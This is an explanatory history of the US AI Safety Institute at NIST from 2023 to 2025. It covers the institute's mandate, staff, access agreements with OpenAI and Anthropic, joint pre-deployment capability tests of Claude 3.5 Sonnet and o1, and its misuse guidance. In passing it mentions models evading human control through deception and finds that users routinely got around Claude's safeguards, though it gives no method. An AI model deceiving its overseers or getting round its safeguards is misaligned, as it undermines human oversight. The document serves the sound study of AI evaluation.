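# The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, 2023 to 2025

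## Founding, mandate and staff

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and write guidance on AI safety. It had no regulatory power and depended on the voluntary cooperation of AI companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission.

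The institute concentrated on frontier models, general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable at the time. Its staff most wanted to do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. Testers often use benchmarks for this, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for scoring and comparing models. For example, the benchmark GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

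NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory for the physical sciences, and took its present name in 1988. By late 2024 it had 3,400 employees and about as many guest researchers and students (Basu, 2024, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*). Its scientists set the national standards for weights and measures, and five people have won Nobel prizes for work they did there. NIST's scientists also studied AI well before ChatGPT. Basu traces their research on speech recognition to the 1990s, and they spent years measuring bias in facial recognition. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Like most of what NIST publishes, it is voluntary.

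### The executive order and the Bletchley announcement

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that covered subjects as varied as visas and robocalls. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), does not name the institute. In section 4.1, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to carry out three tasks. NIST had to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws.

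Section 4.1 required NIST to work out how developers should test their models, but not to test those models itself. The institute later took on that testing. For weapons-related risks, Biden directed the Secretary of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

The order also gave its compulsory powers to a part of the Commerce Department outside NIST. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction,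 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests conducted under guidance that NIST would write.

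Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November, two days after the signing (NIST, 2024). The occasion was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, an international meeting at which the British government launched its own institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce went further than Biden's order in its press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It said the institute would lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, provide testing environments for outside researchers, and work with similar institutes abroad.

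The department presented all this as support for its duties under the order, and later said that Biden had directed NIST to set up the institute. The order itself contained no such instruction, and Congress had passed no law establishing the institute. This made the institute easy to create, and it did not automatically close when President Donald Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the date NIST gives in *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. But its existence depended on the department's continued support.

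### A standards agency instead of a regulator

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, defended placing it in a non-regulatory agency in a July 2024 interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She argued in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that existing regulators already had authority over particular uses of AI, such as decisions on loans or hiring. The frontier models underneath those uses were new and changing quickly, and even their developers could not always explain the outputs. Kelly thought that a body dealing with these models had to be able to revise its advice often, and that it should do research, testing and guidance together so that each could inform the others. NIST had a long record of research and had already worked with outside experts to produce the Risk Management Framework.

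Allen asked why the government needed its own experts if companies already wanted their products to be safe. Kelly replied that preventing threats to national security and public safety was a core function of government. She said the institute could also draw on knowledge the companies lacked, because the defence and intelligence agencies knew about cyberattacks and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services knew about biological risks. She added that laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own standards, and that someone had to settle on the best.

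Safety institutes generally lack direct regulatory power, as All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* points out. Kelly argued that industry still had "a real incentive to get this right", since a serious accident could set back the whole technology. She and Allen also agreed that the institute could influence AI suppliers through their customers. A bank's chief technology officer could read the institute's guidance and ask a supplier whether it followed the recommended practices, and the federal government could do the same as a buyer.

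This explains well why companies would cooperate when testing causes them little trouble. It explains less well why they would cooperate when a test might delay a launch or embarrass them, and the institute would have had only persuasion to rely on. In CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft helped to fund, Allen and his colleague Georgia Adamson offered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as an encouraging precedent. That agency crash-tests new cars and rates them with up to five stars, and manufacturers use good ratings in their advertising. The comparison is rather generous, because the highway agency also writes binding safety standards, can order recalls, and can buy the cars it tests from dealers. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, so the institute had to negotiate agreements with developers before it could test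 anything.

The European Union's AI Office does safety work similar to the institute's, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Allen and Adamson found that it was the only member of the international network of safety institutes with a regulatory role. The Biden administration did require companies to report under the Defense Production Act. Kelly explained that this power belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate part of the Commerce Department, and that the bureau's reporting rules were still unfinished nine months after the order.

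Being outside the regulatory scheme gave the institute some freedom to choose what to examine. A legal duty needs a threshold that companies can check for themselves, which is one reason to base it on computing power. Kelly said that most models then on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the order's limit. But she did not want to confine the institute to models above that limit, because smaller, more efficient models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were also gaining new capabilities. The institute would follow substantial increases in capability in models of any size.

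The department set out the mandate in a written strategy on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the next AI summit, in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals for the institute: to advance the science of AI safety, to demonstrate and spread its practices, and to support the institutions and communities working on it. These goals are broad, but the problems listed with them are more specific, and include the lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and immature methods for testing and validation. The institute therefore set out to test models while its own department considered the methods for doing so underdeveloped. The institute had also recently established a presence in the San Francisco area, close to several of the main developers.

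### The leadership

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the first two leaders in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes Kelly, the director, as a driving force behind the domestic parts of the executive order. She had worked on technology and financial regulation at the White House National Economic Council, and had earlier helped build a startup from its first funding to its sale. Her training was in law and social policy, so others led the technical work. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, already worked at NIST, where she had led the development of the Risk Management Framework. She was to run the main technical programmes, including research and evaluations of large language models.

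Raimondo added five more people on 16 April 2024, as NIST and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The most prominent was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, who would design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security. He was one of the few people who had done this work before, having started a project for independent evaluation of frontier models that later became part of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Earlier he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical research on keeping AI systems in line with human interests.

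The other four had mostly organisational or outward-facing jobs. Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, had managed operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency, the Economic Development Administration. Adam Russell, chief vision officer, had run research programmes, some of them on how to measure trust, at DARPA and IARPA, two government agencies that fund high-risk projects. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford who had written on technology and ethics, took leave to advise the institute and handle its relations with civil society. Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had worked on the Risk Management Framework at NIST and on international AI policy at the White House.

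### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They objected to the hiring process, because Raimondo had supposedly chosen him herself and the department had rushed him through without telling people. They also feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the long-term future of humanity should be a priority.

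This was part of a wider dispute over which AI risks deserve attention. Critics of effective altruism argue that its interest in human extinction draws effort away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Christiano was an easy target for them because he had said on a podcast that there was a 50/50 chance of AI ending in doom, a remark SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated when he was appointed. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without an open competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

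The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge, did not say whether they worked at NIST, and named no one who had threatened to leave. Ars Technica repeated the story after the appointment, but cited the same sources and described the opposition as rumoured. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not answered VentureBeat's questions when it published the story.

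Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only named person to respond in the original article, partly agreed with both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that, he said, the executive order had assigned to NIST and the institute. He also understood why NIST scientists might be uneasy, because they were used to carefully measuring things that exist and the institute was to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if leading scientists did resign.

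Kaushik's account of the order is a little imprecise, since the text does not mention the institute and gives much of the work on weapons to other departments. But biosecurity was among NIST's tasks, and the order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that escapes human control by deception, so Biden had put that kind of risk on the government's agenda months before Christiano arrived. The complaint about speed is also weak, because Biden had told agencies to use special hiring powers to recruit AI experts "rapidly". The more reasonable worry was whether tests for such risks could meet NIST's usual standards of measurement, which Christiano's qualifications could not settle in advance.

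### How many people worked there

No official headcount appears to have been published for this period. Allen and Adamson provide the best available figure, drawing on public statements and private conversations with officials in autumn 2024. They estimated that the more established safety institutes, including the US one, had about 20 to 30 employees each, most of them technical experts. Because the range describes the group, it is only a rough guide to the US institute's size. If it is right, the institute made up less than one per cent of NIST's workforce.

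The staff could call on other NIST scientists and on the members of an outside consortium, so more people contributed to the work than the institute employed. The core team was very new. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025. Probation is the first stage of federal employment, when people are easiest to dismiss.

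## Getting access to unreleased models and testing them

The institute's access to unreleased models began with promises AI companies made to the White House before the institute existed. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, and to share information with governments and each other, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

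The companies' first commitment was to red-teaming, which covered areas including biological and cyber risks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The institute later tested for both. But the commitment did not name the government as the external tester, so a company could have hired a private firm instead. Rob Reich, a political scientist who advised the institute, recalled a stronger promise in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He said that the companies had agreed to give voluntary access to their newest models before deployment, and that the administration created the institute mainly to run the resulting tests. He had no part in the negotiations, so it is hard to tell whether the companies promised this privately or officials interpreted the published wording broadly.

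The commitments had other gaps. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, noted that the commitments did not explicitly specify how red-team results should affect a decision to release a model. According to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

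### The British results came first

The UK institute got access to unreleased models earlier than the US institute did. Leading developers had pledged in 2023 to give it access, but they kept the pledge unevenly. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI had shared models after launch but possibly not before, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). That April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

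In the same month, the US and UK institutes signed a partnership agreement that let them start working together on tests immediately. Anthropic gave the UK institute the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the UK institute shared its test results with the US institute under the agreement, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by MeriTalk. The US institute therefore received findings from a pre-deployment test about two months before it had its own access agreement.

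The partnership also saved the US institute work. Kelly told CSIS in July 2024 that her staff were using British test suites and Inspect, the UK institute's free software library for testing models. The US institute later rebuilt two public benchmarks to run on Inspect.

### The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

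*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explained that a memorandum of this kind is not legally binding. NIST announced no duty to delay a release during testing or to act on the findings. Haven observed that the full agreements were not public, and that the press release gave no consequences for ignoring results and did not define which findings would require action. Reich later said that the agreements covered how access would work and the circumstances in which the parties would share information about the tests. Outsiders could not check how much notice the institute was due or which version of a model it would get. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated the memoranda with the institute's successor, CAISI.

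Four weeks before the announcement, Kelly had told CSIS that the institute had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. She traced these to the White House pledges and similar ones made through the G7. Her statement is defensible if a general pledge counts as a commitment, but NIST announced memoranda with only two companies, even though Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had also made the White House pledge. The institute later tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in a trial with other governments, but that model was already public, so testing it didn't require an agreement.

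Reich thought the negotiations over voluntary testing had probably been easy, because testing served the companies' interests. They could say that an outsider had evaluated their models, which might also protect them if something went wrong and people sued. The prospect of regulation in California may also have encouraged companies to sign. In the same week that they signed, state legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models with penalties for violations, which the governor later vetoed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill. To Reich's knowledge, no company had left the voluntary framework by the time he left the institute in January 2025.

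### How the joint tests worked

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published technical reports on two joint tests of unreleased models in 2024. The first test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the second was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and interpretations.

According to US AISI and UK AISI's Claude report, staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the software environment, and ran the full set. Using separate tasks for practice matters because adjusting the prompts until the model passes the real test would make that test unfair. Staff also found and corrected a few bugs in the real tasks after the full run, so the separation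 was not perfect.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that problems remained after the first full run of the o1 test, so staff returned to the development tasks, made further fixes and ran everything again. In both cases the institutes gave the developer their findings before the model's release and published them afterwards, on 19 November for Claude and 18 December for o1.

For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, a program that works through a task in steps. At each step, software sent the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded in at least one of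 ten tries. This rule is reasonable when an attacker can easily see whether an attempt has worked and try again.

The main scores for hacking and software are below. The tested models were compared with GPT-4o, o1-preview and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 was also compared with the upgraded Claude. Not every test included all of the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
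|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

Where the table gives two figures, the reports contradict themselves.

### Biology

The US institute tested models' biology skills with five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The largest of the five had 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and the smallest had 33 on molecular cloning (assembling and copying pieces of DNA). The others covered laboratory protocols, figures and tables. The institute preferred LAB-Bench to textbook-style tests because models already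 matched experts on many of those, so it would learn little from a slightly higher score. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level biologists.

Those biologists could use software on the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute gave the models a programming environment with biology packages. With these tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the human experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and did significantly worse in the other three categories. o1 matched the experts only on tables, although it came close on sequences. o1 also reached the human level on cloning when the institute took its most frequent answer over 20 tries, but that category has only 33 questions.

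Multiple-choice scores can overstate the ability of a model that is good at eliminating wrong answers. To check for this, the institute rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the models had to supply the answer. o1 did worse on four of the five groups. Some of its errors were tiny, such as giving a length of 380 when the answer was 379, so the stricter format may have slightly exaggerated its weakness.

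None of these tests measured whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The Claude test covered practical research tasks and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The institute said it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real risks, and suggested studies in which people attempt laboratory work with and without AI help. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

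### Hacking

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string of text. The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level competitions. A model could send up to 100 messages in each of its ten tries.

The UK institute had 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by its own and outside experts. Private challenges are less likely to appear in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. "Technical non-expert" meant someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice" meant someone with one to three years of professional experience. Few challenges were above apprentice level.

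The British testers also worked with Claude by hand, giving it hints to find out how much human help it needed. In one hard task with three vulnerabilities, it consistently found two, but even with more hints it could not exploit a flaw in the cryptography, which was the central part of the task. Readers can learn more about the model's limits from this result than from another failed automated run.

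The apprentice-level percentages are less precise than they look, since Claude's lead of 36% to 29% was five tasks to four, out of 14. For o1, the report's opening summary gives 46%, level with the upgraded Claude, but its detailed results give 36% on 13 tasks. The public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%. Six out of 13 tasks is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 is 36%. The report also gives 36% as o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at apprentice level, so someone may have copied that number into the wrong place. The institutes did not explain the discrepancy.

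### Was o1 really better on Cybench?

o1 had the clearest lead of either test on Cybench. It solved 18 of the 40 tasks, or 45%, while the upgraded Claude and o1-preview, the best comparison models, solved 14 each, or 35%. The standard error was about 8 points for each score. This is an estimate of how far a score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. One standard error either side gives o1 a range of about 37% to 53% and the others about 27% to 43%. The ranges overlap, so a reader might dismiss the gap as noise.

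All the models faced the same 40 tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered every score together and left much of the gap intact. It is therefore better to compare the models task by task. o1 solved all 14 tasks that the upgraded Claude solved and four more. If each task counts as 1 when only o1 solved it and 0 otherwise, o1's average lead is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of about 11.

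Still, o1's lead rests on four tasks. If the two models were equally good and chance decided which one solved each task where they differed, o1 would win all four one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but far from proof. Only seven of the 40 tasks separated any of the models, because all five models solved the same 11 and none solved another 22.

o1 solved three tasks that no other model solved, all involving cryptography. It solved one of them on every try and another only once in ten tries. This is decent evidence that o1 was better at cryptographic puzzles, but weak evidence about its general hacking ability.

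### AI development

The institutes tested whether models could do AI research because a model that is poor at a task such as hacking might still help someone build a specialised model that is good at it. The US institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning system. In one task, the agent trains a program to recognise marine wildlife in undersea photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% generally means matching the best human entry.

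The upgraded Claude averaged 57%. The best comparison model scored 48% according to that report's summary but 46% according to its detailed results, and either way the institute did not consider Claude's lead statistically significant. o1 scored almost the same as its best rival.

The test set-up had a marked effect on scores. In the o1 report, the same upgraded Claude averaged 49%, eight points lower than in November. The US institute had since changed the limits from five tries of 60 messages each to ten tries of 100 messages, with at most two hours of computing by the tools. It had also adapted its agents to o1. The o1 report refers to nine tasks, but its average covers eight, because the results for predicting house prices are missing. Leaving out that task does not explain Claude's drop, since its November average would have been about 58% without it. Such a large change for an unchanged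 model is a good reason not to read much into small differences between models.

### Help from other agencies

Kelly had argued that a government tester could use knowledge that companies lacked, and the o1 test drew on such knowledge. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined the institute's own experts in reading transcripts of o1 and the comparison models attempting Cybench tasks. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the tasks were, and on what each model might manage in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The report describes the transcript review but not the reviewers' conclusions, which might have made the published scores more useful.

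On 20 November 2024, the day after it published the Claude results, the institute had created a more permanent arrangement, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. The taskforce's first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. They were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming on subjects such as nuclear security and cyberattacks. The agencies that helped with o1 all belonged to the taskforce or to its member departments, but NIST did not describe their help as the taskforce's work.

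### The limits of short access

Both reports warn that the institutes had only a limited time with the models before release. Users would have months to find better ways of prompting them, which could bring out abilities the tests missed. The testers also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, and a determined user could spend more.

o1 presented a particular difficulty. The early version that OpenAI supplied often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but US AISI and UK AISI accepted that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests. One British result hints at the scale of the problem. On a set of tasks with tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. The test version also lacked some of the safety measures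 that OpenAI planned for the public one.

The Claude test had the opposite bias, because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly to the two Claude models. They did this to avoid underestimating a new danger, but it made the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair. They also tested Claude's safeguards against harmful requests and found that users could routinely get around them, as they could with other companies' models, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

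Both reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or suitable for release. Reich said the staff were "always at pains" to explain that they did not certify safety, since companies had an interest in the public thinking otherwise. When NIST published the results, it did not mention any changes Anthropic or OpenAI had made in response.

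## Agreeing on methods with outside experts and other governments

The same Claude model scored eight points lower on one benchmark when the US institute changed its test set-up. Two institutes could not settle on their own which set-up was right, and their results would have little influence if nobody else accepted the methods. The US institute therefore sought wider agreement, starting with American companies, universities and civil-society groups.

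### The consortium

NIST called for members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris announced the institute. Any organisation interested in AI safety could apply if it had expertise, data, models or products to contribute (NIST, 2023). Applicants had a month to send a letter of interest. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory work with outsiders. NIST expected them to bring knowledge of fields such as AI measurement or economic analysis, and to help with infrastructure for joint projects and space for visiting researchers.

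NIST launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, and Kelly put the number at 280 that July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined, according to AIwire's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute and 200-Member Consortium*. NIST's first membership list (2024) also includes Bank of America, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

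CSIS listed the consortium's nine areas of work, which ranged from benchmarks for harmful capabilities to criteria for the skills of AI workers. By July 2024 the institute had set up task forces on narrower questions. Kelly mentioned task forces on biosecurity, safeguards, and the use of the Risk Management Framework and its new companion for generative AI.

Members presented results at a December 2024 meeting, which NIST summarised. One group had studied how organisations could use a common, voluntary template to report on their management of AI risks. Another had looked for better ways to evaluate whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology, and a third had assessed the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse. Most of the results were lessons and open problems, and the template came closest to being ready for organisations to use.

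In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and gave it six task groups. NIST also put more emphasis on innovation and the adoption of AI, and restarted the group on chemical and biological security.

The consortium gave AI companies a say in the methods for judging their own products, which is a worry because a developer has reason to prefer tests that its models pass and guidance that it already follows. Of the 22 founding members whose names begin with A, about 13 were companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and Apple. This is a crude sample, but it suggests that companies made up more than half of the membership. The agreement also called for members to contribute staff time and infrastructure, which is easier for a large company than for a small charity.

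It made sense for the institute to consult the companies in its consortium, as long as it made the final decisions itself. It had a small staff, and the developers knew more about frontier models than anyone else. Many of the companies were customers for AI, and a bank or a hospital supplier wants reliable tests for the same reasons that the government does. Kelly told CSIS that members from health care and finance brought knowledge of their own industries, and that she hoped the consortium would lead to broad adoption of the guidance. Adoption mattered because the guidance was voluntary and would have no effect if companies ignored it. The institute published two drafts of its guidance on misuse, and comparing them gives some idea of how it handled the companies' advice.

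### Guidance on the misuse of powerful models

The institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) on 26 July 2024, the executive order's 270-day deadline. It covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems and generating sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The institute left out bias, discrimination and factual errors, which it had covered in other guidance, and addressed the draft mainly to the companies that first develop a model.

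The draft sets seven objectives for developers: anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about the whole process. Each objective comes with practices, detailed recommendations, and a list of documents that would show what the developer had done.

Take the objective on theft. Suppose a developer is planning a model that it expects to be much better than existing ones at finding flaws in software. Following the earlier objectives, it has already described how criminals might use the model to automate attacks, and has decided how much risk it considers unacceptable. It would then take these steps:

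1. Work out who might steal the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run it. The developer would consider each thief's resources, motives and skill, including those of its own employees. It might also hire specialists to try to break in.
2. Before training the model, combine its expected capabilities with the estimated probability of theft, and compare the result with the limit it has set. If the risk is too high, the developer would change its plans or halt development until it had dealt with the problem.
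3. Improve security, for instance by restricting which employees can reach the weights and by blocking the transfer of very large amounts of data. It would then assess the risk of theft again.

The developer would also keep summaries of its evidence, risk assessments and security measures, which it could show to the public or to selected outsiders.

This procedure is demanding, since it could stop a developer from building a model. But the institute gave no formula for combining capabilities with the probability of theft, and it let each developer choose its own limit, so two companies with similar models could follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

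A developer that intends to publish its model's weights also has little reason to prevent their theft. Under the objective on release, the institute warned that publishing weights can greatly reduce a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. The warning is correct, but developers of open models could follow only part of the guidance.

### The comments and the second draft

The institute allowed 45 days for comments on the July draft, and more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Several thought the institute had treated different models and risks too much alike. SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, objected that the draft assumed dual-use models were uniform. It also wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational"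 where no technical guidance existed on how to follow them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but asked for a way to report misuse and for attention to systems in which several AI agents interact.

Others wanted the guidance to be easier to act on. In its response to the draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed arranging the objectives in the order of a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, repeated its call for "actionable" strategies for reducing risk. It made this criticism publicly even though it belonged to the consortium.

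The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, commented in support of open models. It welcomed a recent statement about these models from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

The institute published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. For open models, the main change was a greater emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If similar models are already available, publishing the weights of one more may add little danger. The July draft had included this comparison, but the January draft made it part of the document's scope. The institute also accepted that a developer's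 size and resources could affect how it followed the practices.

Several other changes resemble what commenters had requested. The January draft includes a diagram that places the objectives along a model's life cycle, and suggests that members of the public report misuse to incident databases. A footnote concedes that developers may not be able to achieve every objective fully with current science. The institute also added advice for cloud providers, app stores and other businesses that handle models, along with long appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

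The advice on setting limits became weaker. In July the institute had asked each developer to define and document a level of unacceptable risk for every threat. In January it asked developers to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities, while considering costs, benefits and the organisation's tolerance for risk, so a company could now follow the guidance without writing down a limit. The institute also removed the separate practice of checking the risk of theft against that limit before development, but it still recommended halting development if the risk rose and the developer had not dealt with it.

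These changes made things easier for developers, but they are weak evidence that industry captured the institute. Precise limits are hard to justify when nobody can measure the risk well, as the institute admitted in both drafts. The new appendices also gave outsiders more detail for judging a company's work.

Comments on the January draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. NIST reports that CAISI has since worked on other documents in the same series, including one on the statistics of evaluating language models. Companies could still use the drafts, but a bank that wanted its AI supplier to follow an agreed government standard on misuse could cite only a draft.

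### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Raimondo announced plans for a network of safety institutes, along with the US institute's strategy. The network built on the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. CSIS noted that the statement did not set specific goals and only suggested activities such as coordinating research and developing tests together. Italy and Germany had signed the statement but were not among the network's first members. Kenya joined the list of members in September.

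Allen and Adamson, writing for CSIS before the network's first meeting, gave practical reasons for the effort. A company that had to prove its product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions would face high costs, and small institutes could save money by not repeating each other's research. They also saw an advantage for the United States, because the EU's AI Office had to prepare codes of practice for frontier developers, most of them American, and might borrow from the network's work. The main drawback was the demand on the time of government AI experts, who were few and already had many other international meetings to attend.

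The network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, with the US institute as the first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that wanted to reach "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" and encourage countries to adopt compatible practices. They chose to work on research, testing, interpreting test results, and including countries at all stages of development.

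They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to NIST's fact sheet for the meeting. Hardly anyone would object to these qualities, so they were much easier to agree on than a method for conducting an assessment.

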